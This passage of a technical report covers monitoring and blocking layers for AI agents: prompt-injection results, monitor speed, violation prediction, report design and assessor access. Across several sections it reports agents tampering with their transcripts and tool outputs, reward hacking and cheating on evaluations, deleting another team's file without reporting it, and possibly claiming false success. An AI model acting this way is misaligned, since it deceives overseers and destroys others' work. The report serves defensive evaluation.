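Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues counted attempted violations in the 400 simulated missions, which also show how blocking affects an agent's work. The planner was a script, not a language model. It knew the travel times and tools but not the rules, and it tried to deliver a casualty's record to the medical facility that was quickest to reach. The missions varied at random in whether that facility was permitted, whether any permitted facility was reachable, whether command had already authorised the release, and whether the record contained personal data.

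When the layer refused a call, the script used the stated reason to choose its next step. If the destination was wrong, it tried the next facility. If a permission was missing, it asked for the permission and tried again.

| Measure | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Missions with a violation | 77.0% | 0% |
| Missions that delivered the record | 100% | 85.0% |

The planner still made a permitted delivery in 80.5% of the 308 missions with a refusal, usually after two extra tool calls and one extra round of planning. It correctly abandoned the other 60 missions because no permitted facility was reachable.

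The drop in deliveries makes the layer look more harmful than it was. Without the layer, 308 of the 400 deliveries involved a violation, so only 92 were lawful. With the layer, there were 340 lawful deliveries. By the measure that Kamath and colleagues use, which counts only successes that follow the policy, blocking raised the planner's success rate from 23% to 85%.

Using a script made the layer the only difference between the two sets of runs, so the experiment is good evidence that the layer caused the change. It is much weaker evidence about recovery from refusals, because the script always read the reason for a refusal and responded sensibly. A language model might repeat the same call, look for another tool with the same effect, or give up and tell the user it had succeeded.

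The team also ran a small trial with a real language model, Llama 3.2 3B, which is tiny by current standards. They did 12 runs in each of four conditions: with or without the layer, and with or without a malicious instruction hidden in the agent's data.

| Condition | Runs with a violation, no layer | Runs with a violation, with layer |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| No malicious instruction | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

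The trial had too few runs to estimate violation rates. Even zero violations in 12 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 24%. The trial does show that the layer can handle calls written by a language model, which the scripted experiment couldn't show.

The layer also refused an average of 4.6 calls per run without the malicious instruction, compared with 2.4 per run with it. Most of the runs without the instruction would never have reached a forbidden state, so the agent spent much of its time working around unnecessary refusals. The model could replan after each refusal, but a developer who plans to use blocking should count refusals in ordinary runs as well as in attacks.

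Explaining a refusal could help an attacker get around the rule. The researchers tested this and found no effect, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

### How early the flags come

A flag can prevent harm only if it arrives before the harmful call takes effect. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues measured this timing in recorded attacks, using their five general rules about approval before risky actions.

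| When a rule first flagged the run | AgentDojo (1,931 successful attacks) | STAC (483 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the final harmful call | 52.4% | 11.8% |
| At the harmful call | 17.7% | 61.5% |
| Never | 29.9% | 26.7% |

When a rule flagged an AgentDojo attack early, the median lead was one tool call and the longest was 13. Early flags were much rarer in STAC, where the steps before the last one are designed to look harmless.

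The AgentDojo figure probably overstates how often the rules detected the attack itself in advance, because any earlier flag counts, even one on an action the user wanted. In a banking run, for example, the agent might pay the user's electricity bill and later send money to an attacker. Since these recordings contain no approvals, the rules would flag the first payment, and the run would count as an early warning. The rules often raise false alarms on harmless runs, which suggests that this is common.

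A flag at the harmful call still comes in time to stop the harm if the layer holds the call back while it checks, but not if the tool is already running. The AgentDojo runs were recordings of GPT-4o, so they can't show what the agent would have done after an intervention. It might have dropped the attacker's request or tried it again in another form.

### The cost of waiting for a verdict

Holding back every call is practical only if the checks are fast. Program checks are easily fast enough, but language-model judges can take longer than the tools they check. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) timed both kinds on 300 proposed agent actions. (It is unrelated to Red Hat's tool of the same name.) *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) timed several other checkers on four sets of agent runs.

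| Check | Time per event or call | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| C-Trace's privacy rules | 1.8 microseconds (median) | Kahani and colleagues |
| Three monitors for the evacuation agent | 4.9 microseconds (median) | Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues |
| AgentTrust's rules | 1.7 milliseconds (median) | Yang |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge | 1.3 seconds (median) | Yang |
| NeMo Guardrails, using DeepSeek-V3 | 3.6 seconds (median) | Yang |
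| GuardAgent, which uses a language model | 5.3–7.0 seconds | Lin, Yu and colleagues |

The fastest monitors were more than a hundred thousand times faster than the judges. The teams used different computers and tasks, and Yang's figures for DeepSeek-V3 include the time to reach a remote server, but these differences can't explain a gap that large.

In a run with 200 tool calls, the evacuation monitors would add about a thousandth of a second in total. The DeepSeek judge would add about four and a half minutes if it checked every call, or about 75 hours over 1,000 such runs done one after another.

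How long a program check takes depends on the rule. In the evacuation study, a check that only looked something up took about 1.4 microseconds. Checks on where a record could travel took longer because the monitor had to search the network for a path. Both times are negligible compared with the time the agent's own model takes to respond.

Developers can reduce the delay from a judge by calling it less often and giving it less text to process. AgentTrust is designed to send an action to its judge only when the rules give an ambiguous result. It also saves earlier judgements, so when a long conversation grows by one message, the judge processes mainly the new text. In a simulated workload of 100 sessions with 50 turns each, this cut the number of tokens the judge processed by 87.1%.

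The agent can also carry on while the judge works. The Agents SDK offers both arrangements for checks on a user's request. With a blocking check, the agent waits for the verdict before it starts. With a parallel check, both start together, and a bad verdict interrupts the agent, which may already have done some work. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends blocking when starting the agent is too costly or risky, and running in parallel when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work.

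In a simulator, a forbidden refund harms nobody, so a test that only logs violations can run its judge in parallel or after the run. The agent needs to wait for the judge only if the test is meant to measure blocking or warning. It can wait for the program checks on every call, since nobody would notice the delay.

Parallel checks can make the trace confusing. If the judge finishes checking the email at e6 only after the agent has sent e7, the layer should attach the flag to e6 and record separately when the verdict arrived. Otherwise the developer may blame the wrong event.

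A check that makes the agent wait can distort the simulation's timing. If a simulator's clock, like the one in *Gaia2*, kept running during a five-second check, new emails could arrive and deadlines could pass while the agent waited. The simulator should pause its clock during checks, unless the real system will have the same delay and the developer wants to include it.

A human reviewer is slower than any judge. When a call needs human approval, the Agents SDK pauses the run, saves its state, and resumes the same run after the person decides. A reviewer could therefore approve a simulated refund the next morning, as long as the simulated shop's clock was stopped overnight.

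A check's position matters as much as its speed. In the Agents SDK, checks on the user's request run only for the first agent in a chain, and checks on the final answer run only for the agent that produces it. If the shop's first agent hands refunds to a second one, neither kind of check would examine the second agent's refund call, so the shop should attach the check for R1 to the refund tool.

Checks can also fail to run. If a check in OpenAI's library can't run, for example because the model name is invalid, the library by default continues as if the check had found nothing. It also has a strict mode that raises an error. With the default, a spelling mistake in the judge's configuration could give the shop a report that shows no violations in any run. AgentTrust instead marks an action for review when its judge is unreachable. In a test report, the layer should record that the check didn't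 run, because neither "satisfied" nor "violated" would be true.

### Predicting a violation

An unsettled verdict means that some continuations break the rule, but it doesn't give their probability. *Pro2Guard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates that probability from earlier runs and intervenes when it gets too high.

Their system first reduces each moment of a run to a few true-or-false conditions. In their example, a household robot must never have a fork inside a microwave that is on. The two conditions are whether the fork is inside and whether the microwave is on, which gives four states, plus one for a finished task. The system then counts how often recorded runs moved from each state to each other state. It uses these counts to build a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

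The probability x(s) of eventually reaching the unsafe state from state s follows from the probabilities of the next step:

x(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) · x(s′)

The sum runs over every possible next state s′. The value of x is 1 for the unsafe state and 0 for a finished task.

The shop could do the same for R1. Suppose a customer has asked for a refund and the agent hasn't read the date. In past runs, the agent's next step was to refund the order 30% of the time, to read the date 60% of the time, and to do something irrelevant 10% of the time, which left it in the same state. If reading the date removes the risk, then:

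x = 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.1 × x

This gives x = 0.3 / 0.9, or about 0.33. The layer could warn the agent at e3, one step before the refund.

In the robot example, the estimated risk is 0.04 at the start and 0.34 once the fork is in the microwave. With a threshold of 0.05, the system intervenes when the fork goes in, before anyone switches the microwave on.

Intervening early can sharply reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In tests on household tasks with a threshold of 0.1, Pro2Guard intervened in time in up to 93.6% of the unsafe tasks, but when the intervention was to stop the robot, the robot completed only 17.54% of tasks. When the threshold was tuned and the intervention was a prompt to reconsider, the system made 65.37% of the unsafe tasks safe and the robot completed 80.4% of tasks. Each prediction took 5–30 milliseconds.

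DreamGuard, a newer system, replaces the hand-written conditions with a small neural network that updates a summary of the run after each step. It can pass an action, hold it or block it, and takes 25 milliseconds on average. Lin, Yu and colleagues trained it on SafetyDrift, a set of runs in which danger builds up over several steps. On new runs from the same set, it intervened before the first dangerous action in 96.3% of the unsafe runs, an average of 3.6 steps ahead, and raised false alarms in 3.7% of the safe ones. All the false alarm rates reported for this set are multiples of 1/27, so the test probably included only 27 safe runs.

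DreamGuard performed worse on runs unlike its training data. On ASSE-Security, a set of runs involving problems such as data leaks and stolen credentials, it intervened before the first dangerous action in only 34.8% of the unsafe runs. On AgentDojo, it raised false alarms in 29.4% of the safe runs. Low early-detection rates are partly unavoidable because many of these attacks give little warning. The false alarms, however, suggest that a predictor needs training examples from the agent it will monitor. The shop would also have to retrain the predictor after changing the agent's model or instructions, because the old runs would no longer represent the agent's behaviour.

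A prediction can't count as a violation under any of the shop's rules. A predicted risk of 0.33 means a two-in-three chance that the agent complies, and if the run stops there, the developer can't find out what the agent would have done. When the predicted risk is high, it is better to save the simulator's state at that point and continue from it many times. If the agent skips the date in 40 of 100 continuations, the developer has 40 real violations to examine and a direct measurement of how often this situation leads to one.

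## What a violation report contains and how it is read

After the runs, developers and managers use the violation report to decide what to do about the flags. A developer needs to see which email the layer flagged and why it classified that email as an advertisement, not just "R2 violated". If the layer flagged 67 runs out of 1,000, a manager can't tell from that count alone how often the agent misbehaves, because some of the flags are wrong.

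### The report for e6

C-Trace writes a very short record for each violation. In an example from Kahani and colleagues, a customer falsely claims to have agreed to marketing, the agent tries to send a marketing email as the ninth event, and the monitor adds this line to its log:

⟨P₁, 9, email, block⟩

The four parts are the rule (P₁ is the consent rule), the event, the category of data and the response. This is enough for sorting and counting violations, but a developer who wants to fix one needs more. A fuller report for the shop's marketing email might look like this, with invented details:

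| Part | Report for e6 |
|---|---|
| Rule | R2, version 3: no marketing email without recorded consent |
| Event | e6, 10:00:20 simulated time: the agent called send_email |
| Witness | the text of the email; no consent from this customer in the starting records or in e1 to e5 |
| Data involved | email address, used for marketing |
| Verdict | presumably violated: a judge classified the text as an advertisement, and 46 of its 50 hand-checked flags under R2 were correct |
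| Response | logged; the simulated email went out and the run continued |
| Replay | scenario 212, run 7, saved state before e6, and the versions of the model, instructions, tools, simulator and judge |

The report includes the version number because the shop will edit its rules. If the shop later exempts emails about returned goods, an old report of an R2 violation may describe something the new rule allows. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, also record a hash of the rules, a short code that is computed from the rules' text and changes if anyone edits that text.

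The witness is harder to write when the violation is that something didn't happen. If an agent mentions a customer after an erasure request, C-Trace can report two events, the request and the later message. If an agent emails a customer without consent, the only event to report is the email. The report should therefore list where the layer looked for consent, so that a developer who knows of consent records in another system can spot the mistake.

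A verdict can also depend on several checks. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues require every refusal to identify the rule and the evidence behind it. They attach a set of evidence to each decision, listing the monitors that found a problem and any that determined that the rule applied. In the report for e6, the set would list the program that found no consent and the judge that recognised the advertisement. In their 400 simulated missions, 248 of the 308 cases with a refusal involved both a forbidden destination and a missing permission. A developer who saw only the missing permission might fix it and then be refused on the next attempt because of the destination.

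"Replay" can mean rechecking the stored trace to test the verdict, or rerunning the agent from the saved state to see whether it breaks the rule again. The agent may behave differently the second time, so one rerun without a violation doesn't refute the report.

### Logs that other people can check

An auditor needs C-Trace's audit trace, because the accepted trace lacks the blocked events. Kahani and colleagues also wrote their rules as a policy file that an auditor can run on a stored trace with standard software. On 720 generated traces, the file gave the same verdicts as the monitor. An auditor could therefore repeat the shop's checks without the shop's monitor. Repeating the checks wouldn't reveal an error in the trace itself, such as an email address that the recogniser missed.

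*Agentao* (2026) describes a program for running agents under a policy and a way to detect gaps in its log. Every attempted tool call should have a record of the decision to allow or deny it. An allowed call that runs should also have a start and an end, and a denied call should end as cancelled. If the shop's log contains a decision but no ending, either something crashed or the log lost an event.

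Kaul and colleagues go further and propose a signed receipt for every action. It has five parts:

Receipt = (Action, Governance, Judgments, Outcome, Signatures)

The "Governance" part of the receipt identifies the exact versions of the permissions and rules that applied. In one example, an advertising agent wants to launch a campaign. Its access token permits the launch, but its owner's rules require a review, so the outcome is "review" and the receipt lists human approval as an obligation. The agent signs the receipt, then the checking service signs both the receipt and the agent's signature. An auditor can verify the receipt later by checking the signatures, retrieving the listed versions of the rules and working out the decision again. The published work includes the design and a plan for testing it, but no results.

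The records need protection because agents may tamper with them. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) recounts that investigators of the Hugging Face breach found agents had looked for ways to tamper with their transcripts, and had altered what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. The paper's own system pays users when an agent breaks a promise. After every record, it signs the session's identifier, the number of records so far and a hash of all of them, then sends the signed data to the user. If anyone later changes one of those records, the hash no longer matches.

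Signatures and hashes can show that a record hasn't changed since someone signed it, but not that it was true or complete. For the shop's internal tests, storing the trace where the agent can't write to it may be enough. Signed records are more useful when an outsider has to rely on them.

### Keeping personal data out of the report

A report about leaked data can leak the data again. If the report for e6 contained the customer's email address, everyone who read the shop's bug list would see it. Erasure is the most awkward case because a log that proves the agent mentioned an erased customer may also preserve the customer's name.

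C-Trace's short record exposes less private information because it gives the category "email" instead of the address. The full audit trace still contains the event, so fewer people should have access to it than to the short record. Hua and colleagues similarly publish only hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to alter. The company running the agent keeps the traces because they may contain private information.

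A judge also reads the trace. The data company Snowflake uses a language model to look for dangerous activity by agents, and replaces identities with aliases before the model reads a session. An automatic scan then searches for remaining sensitive data, and if it finds any, the session fails and the model receives none of it. Aliases suit the shop too, because "customer A" in e1 and e6 is still recognisably the same person.

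Using invented customers makes it easier to keep sensitive information out of a violation report, but doesn't remove the risk. A team may have copied real records into its simulator, and a trace can contain working passwords or confidential instructions.

### Counting violations

A violation rate depends on what the developer divides by. Suppose the shop does 1,000 runs with 8,000 events in total. The agent sends advertisements in 100 of the runs, and in 20 of these the customer hasn't consented. Those 20 runs contain 25 forbidden emails because some customers receive more than one.

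| Count | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Per event | 25 / 8,000 | 0.3% |
| Per run | 20 / 1,000 | 2% |
| Per run with an opportunity | 20 / 100 | 20% |

The rate per run is the best guide to how many customers would have a problem, provided the scenarios resemble real requests. The rate per opportunity better measures how well the agent follows R2, because the rule doesn't come up in most runs. The rate per event is the least useful, since an agent could halve it by doing the same work in twice as many steps.

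A monitor's detection rate also depends on which attacks are counted. The rules written by Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues flagged 72% of all the STAC attacks, but 100% of those that ended in an action their event types covered. A developer who saw only the 72% might try to fix the rules' logic, when the missed attacks were due to missing event types.

One mistake can produce several reports. Both R2 and the general consent rule would flag e6, and an agent that retries a failed email three times would produce three flags. Snowflake splits long sessions into overlapping pieces, so the detector can process the same action twice. Snowflake then merges the results into one finding per session. Hua and colleagues pay out at most once for each promise in each session. The shop could merge reports about the same rule and customer within a run but keep the number of attempts, because an agent that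 tries again after a refusal may be more worrying than one that stops.

Some teams count both the runs that contain violations and the individual actions that break rules. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an LLM monitor labelled both runs and actions in simulated hacking tasks. This is useful because models sometimes tried more than one way of cheating in a single run.

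**Severity.** A rate of 2% means something different for unwanted advertisements than for deleted accounts. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* sorts 3,607 complaints about AI agents by how hard the damage was to repair:

| Level | Meaning | Share of complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | no real damage | 40.7% |
| Minor | recoverable loss | 38.1% |
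| Significant | real cost to recover | 17.1% |
| Severe | irreversible or critical harm | 3.4% |

The remaining 0.7% have no rating. These are unverified reports from users, labelled by a language model, so they don't show how often agents cause harm. But the scale is easy to apply to a simulated run by asking what would have happened in the real shop. The refund at e4 would probably be minor, because the shop could ask for the money back. Sending one customer's address to another could be severe, because the shop can't undo the disclosure. Severity should be separate from confidence, so that a possible disaster with weak evidence doesn't look the same as a trivial fault with strong evidence.

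**Small samples.** Even with perfect verdicts, 20 violations in 1,000 runs don't prove that the true rate is 2%. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues use Wilson intervals to express this uncertainty:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the shop, the interval runs from 1.3% to 3.1%.

With no violations, the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²). For nine runs this is 3.84/12.84, or 29.9%, the limit that Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues reported for their nine attacks. The shop would need about 380 runs without a violation to bring the limit below 1%.

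The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If the shop repeats 20 scenarios 50 times each, it learns a lot about those 20 situations but much less about the rest of its customers' requests. In that case it should report a rate for each scenario as well as the average.

### Why most reports can be wrong

The layer also makes mistakes, such as those of an LLM judge. Suppose that 20 of the shop's 1,000 runs contain a violation, and that the layer catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the compliant runs. Those figures sound good, but they lead to this result:

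| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No violation | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 reports (27%) are correct, because there are so many compliant runs that false alarms on 5% of them outnumber all the real violations. Catching every violation would raise the share of correct reports only to 29%, but reducing the false alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 65%.

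The same layer's reports would be correct much more often on harder scenarios. If 200 of the 1,000 runs contained a violation, it would produce 180 correct reports and 40 wrong ones, so 82% would be correct. A developer therefore can't expect the share of correct reports from a set of deliberate attacks to hold for ordinary customers.

The result can be even worse with measured error rates. Across three benchmarks, Hua and colleagues' system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, with a false alarm rate of 6.7%. At those rates, the shop would get about 13 correct reports and 66 wrong ones, so only 16% would be correct. When the researchers made agents record approvals and other relevant facts as structured data, detection rose to 79.8% and false alarms to 7.4%. About 18% of the shop's reports would then be correct.

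#### Recovering the true rate

The layer flagged 6.7% of the runs, more than three times the true violation rate of 2%. If the developer knows the layer's error rates, a formula from disease screening called the Rogan–Gladen correction can recover the true rate. Let p be the true rate, q the flagged rate, s the share of violations caught and f the false alarm rate. The flagged runs are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

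q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (q − f) / (s − f) = (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02

The estimate depends heavily on the false alarm rate, f. It would be 3.1% if f were 4%, and 0.8% if f were 6%. At 7% the formula would give a negative rate, a sign that one of the inputs is wrong or that chance has distorted the sample. The shop would have to label about 1,800 compliant runs by hand to measure a 5% false alarm rate to within one percentage point. Even if it knew both error rates exactly, chance variation in the 6.7% would leave an interval from about 0.2% to 3.8%.

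At this scale, it is easier to have a person read all 67 flagged runs. If the reviewer confirms 18, the shop can divide 18 by the 90% catch rate to estimate 20 violations in total, without needing the false alarm rate.

A violation report also needs the monitor's catch rate, the share of actual violations that it flags. This is hard to measure because nobody can count the violations that went unnoticed. AISI tested its monitor on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, and treats its published rates of cheating as lower bounds. Examples that people find may be easier to detect than average, so a catch rate measured on them could be too high.

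The alternative is to read runs that nobody flagged. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) described a search for cheating that used two methods of flagging runs, both with a very high false alarm rate. One method looked for unusually high scores. For three groups of tasks where this method had found cheating, METR read every run and found far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so hadn't raised the score.

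#### Snowflake's 610 sessions

Snowflake's experience suggests that 27% may be optimistic. Its reviewers read 610 sessions from internal use that the detector had flagged as possible misuse:

| Reviewers' decision | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 |
| Candidate | 2 |
| More context needed | 26 |
| Authorised work | 561 |

3.4% of the flags were confirmed. If all the candidates and unresolved cases were real, the share would rise to 8.0%. Most of the false alarms were legitimate jobs that looked risky, such as security reviews and permission checks. The detector's confidence did not reliably indicate which flags were real.

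A low share of correct flags doesn't necessarily mean that a detector is bad. If about one session in 500 contained a violation, a detector with the error rates in the shop example would be right in 3.4% of its reports. Snowflake doesn't give the total number of sessions or the number of violations the detector missed, so readers can't calculate a violation rate from its results. The results also come from real work and include misuse by people as well as agents that did more than they should have.

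The reviewers needed to know who owns the system, whether anyone authorised the action, what the user asked for and what effect the action had. Snowflake now wants its detector to put these four things at the top of the evidence. The shop's report for e6 should therefore also mention that the customer asked only for a refund.

### Developers, assessors and the public

Developers need the most detail because they have to fix the agent. They should also record what they decided about each report. At Snowflake, a reviewer can confirm a finding, mark the activity as legitimate or ask for more context, and must give a reason. Nobody can overwrite an earlier decision. If the detector fails on a session, the failure stays visible and the session doesn't count as harmless.

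Outside assessors check whether a company's own conclusions are right, which often requires access to confidential material. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company uses them because it can't publish all its safety information, some of which is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to internal systems similar to what its own risk assessment teams have.

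Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the permitted redactions cover areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. Other assessors have weaker rights, and those on Anthropic's lowest tier of access investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish.

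OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November 2026. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). One of them, Apollo Research, has a team of six working inside the company for four months. It may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Another, Transluce, will spend six weeks studying how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and reward hacking (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

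Critics think these agreements are too restrictive. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and chooses which employees its assessors may talk to. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but thinks it falls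 short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

How much a redaction matters depends on what it removes. An assessor can still check the report for e6 if the customer's name is removed, but not if the text of the email is, because the verdict depends on whether the email was an advertisement. If the shop withheld whole reports, the assessor would need to know how many were withheld, or any violation rate they calculated would be too low.

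Reviewers' time is also limited. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site and so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, the agents' output often lacked key details or was wrong. Summaries written by AI agents are much easier to check when the violation report points to exact events.

The public usually sees only violation rates. On December 1, 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks, including one that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and didn't file a report.

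The score in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports scores ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. The gap between the lowest and highest scores is so large that it is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 1.1%, could easily be.

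An average can also hide where the cheating happened. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. The 20% is more relevant to a developer whose product resembles that scenario.

Because the scenarios give agents a chance to cheat, the score is closer to a rate per opportunity than a rate for everyday work. Gray Swan argues that agents meet such chances many times a day, so even a low rate adds up, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. If opportunities were independent, an agent with a 0.8% chance of cheating at each one would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100.

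Gray Swan funds the public tests itself and has full editorial control, according to its launch announcement (Gray Swan, 2026). It also does private evaluations for AI companies, and it developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models appear in the tracker. It has published a conflict-of-interest policy. It keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data, but this also prevents readers from checking whether they would call the same behaviour cheating.

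## How far a report from a simulated run can be trusted

Suppose the shop fixes its agent, repeats all 1,000 runs and gets a report with no violations. It would like to conclude that the agent will follow the rules with real customers. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The rules express what the shop wants.
2. The checker applies the rules correctly.
3. The validation layer sees every relevant action.
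4. The scenarios resemble the situations the agent will meet in use.
5. The agent behaves in the simulator as it would outside.

A conclusion that depends on several likely premises can still be doubtful. If each of these five premises independently had a 90% chance of being true, there would be only a 59% chance that all of them were true.

A report of a violation depends on far fewer premises than a clean report does. If the layer flags a refund and a person confirms from the trace that the agent never read the date, the agent can make this mistake, however unusual the scenario was. A developer can act on a confirmed violation immediately, but should test the premises behind a clean report before relying on it.

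### Wrong and missing rules

A checker compares the agent's actions with the rules, so it can't detect that a rule is wrong. Somebody has to compare the rule with what the shop or the law requires.

Kahani and colleagues describe C-Trace's formulas as one reasonable reading of the GDPR. They also had a language model judge their runs from the text of the law, and its judgments about consent often differed from the formulas' results. The model reported violations in 4% of the harmless conversations. Those could be the model's mistakes or real problems that the formulas don't cover, and a lawyer would have to read the conversations to find out.

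The shop can do something similar on a small scale. The manager responsible for refunds could judge a few dozen runs, including some borderline cases, before seeing the checker's verdicts. Each disagreement points to a wrong rule, a fault in the checker or a mistake by the manager. The manager should also read some unflagged runs to look for behaviour that no rule covers but the shop wouldn't accept.

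### Agreement between checkers

C-Trace's monitor gave the same verdicts as MonPoly on all 400 generated traces, and the same verdicts as the auditors' policy file on all 720 traces in a second comparison. The 400 traces were 320 attacks, split evenly across four services and four kinds of attack, and 80 harmless conversations. The 720 traces included a second style of attack.

Agreement among the three versions is good evidence against programming mistakes, because a bug would escape notice only if it produced the same wrong verdicts in different programs. It doesn't show that the rules are right, since all three versions encode the same policy. For example, C-Trace's consent formula lets one customer's consent cover another customer in the same run, so three correct implementations of it would all give the same wrong verdict. The three versions also read the same typed events, so if the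 recogniser misses an email address, the address is missing from the input to all three.

Two checkers can also agree on a rule only because no test trace breaks it. When MonPoly matched the monitor built by Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, two of its six formulas never reported anything. These formulas require a clearance and a launch authorisation before an aircraft leaves, and none of the attacks omitted either one. Reporting no violations was correct, but the monitors would also have agreed if neither could detect a missing clearance. A developer who compares two checkers should therefore count how many test traces break each rule.

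A second engine is still worth using. When the team repeated the comparison with DejaVu, they found that their own export had put some events in the wrong place.

### Planting known violations

The most direct way to test a checker is to give it traces for which the developer already knows the right verdict. The shop could start with the trace of a compliant run and make one change at a time:

| Change to the compliant trace | Correct result |
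|---|---|
| Delete the lookup that returned the order's date | R1 violated at the refund |
| Change the order's date to 45 days ago | R1 violated at the refund |
| Move the customer's consent to after the marketing email | R2 violated at the email |
| Delete the message about the refund | R3 violated at the end of the run |
| Add a lookup of an unrelated product | no violation |

Editing a finished trace tests the rules and the monitor, but not the steps that record events and assign their types. To test those steps too, the shop can replace the agent in the simulator with a short script that deliberately breaks the rules. If the script sends an advertisement but the trace contains no marketing event, the fault is in a step before the monitor.

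The number of planted violations limits what the test can show. If the layer catches all 60, its miss rate could still be as high as 6% by the Wilson formula. That limit applies only to violations like the planted ones, and real violations may be harder to recognise.

The test also needs compliant runs, because a layer that flagged everything would catch every planted violation. In the work of Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, a faulty permission lookup made the layer refuse all 33 legitimate requests, a fault that only compliant runs could reveal.

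Their scenario generator exposed the fault because it produced legitimate and forbidden versions of the same situation, which differed only in the detail that decides whether the agent breaks the rule. Everything else varied at random, including distances, delays and harmless extra calls. After the team corrected the lookup, the results on the hand-written scenarios did not change, which confirms that those scenarios could not have detected the problem.

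Some known faults are hard to fix. Kahani and colleagues' category recogniser gets four cases wrong, and they keep these as permanent tests that they expect to fail, so that nobody forgets them. The shop could list such cases in its violation reports.

A developer can also use saved traces to try a better checker on old runs. In March 2026, Anthropic applied an improved cheating detector to results it had already published for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of web research. The detector found three cases that the original had missed, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Without the saved runs, Anthropic would have had to repeat the test to make this correction.

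### Every tool with the same effect

A rule holds only if the check covers every tool that can produce the restricted effect. Suppose the shop attaches R1 to its refund tool and later adds a tool that issues store credit. The agent can now return a customer's money without triggering R1, even though the rule is sensible and the monitor has no bugs.

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues don't claim to have found every problem. They found the gaps in their coverage through three separate accidents, including one where an agent ran into a gap during a live run. They found two faults in the enforcement only after finishing the rest of their evaluation, so they had to recalculate every result.

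Starting from effects is safer than starting from tools. The shop can list the effects its rules restrict, such as money leaving the shop or personal data reaching an outsider, and then list every tool that can cause each one. A script should try each of these tools and repeat the test whenever somebody adds a new one. Missing trace fields need a similar review.

### Scenarios written by the authors of the rules

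People who write a rule tend to test it with the violations they had in mind when they wrote it. The rule catches those violations, so the test overstates how well it works. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues acknowledge that this problem applies to their attacks. Their second set of scenarios, about military supply convoys, gave the same results as the evacuation set in every comparison. But they built each convoy attack as a counterpart to an evacuation attack, so the match shows that the system works in a new setting but doesn't confirm its catch rate.

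The small number of attacks is a separate problem. Their full system missed none of the nine evacuation attacks under its strict setting. If its true miss rate were 30%, it would catch each attack with a probability of 0.7, and nine in a row with a probability of:

0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04

A system that misses almost a third of attacks would still catch all nine about one time in 25. A system that misses 20% would do so 13% of the time. Nine successes can't rule out such miss rates, which is why the upper limit is close to 30%.

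The 400 generated runs, about half of them attacks, lowered this limit to 1.8%, but only for random variations on seven kinds of situation. The limit doesn't apply to kinds of situation that the designers didn't think of, and running 4,000 more variations on the same seven wouldn't change that.

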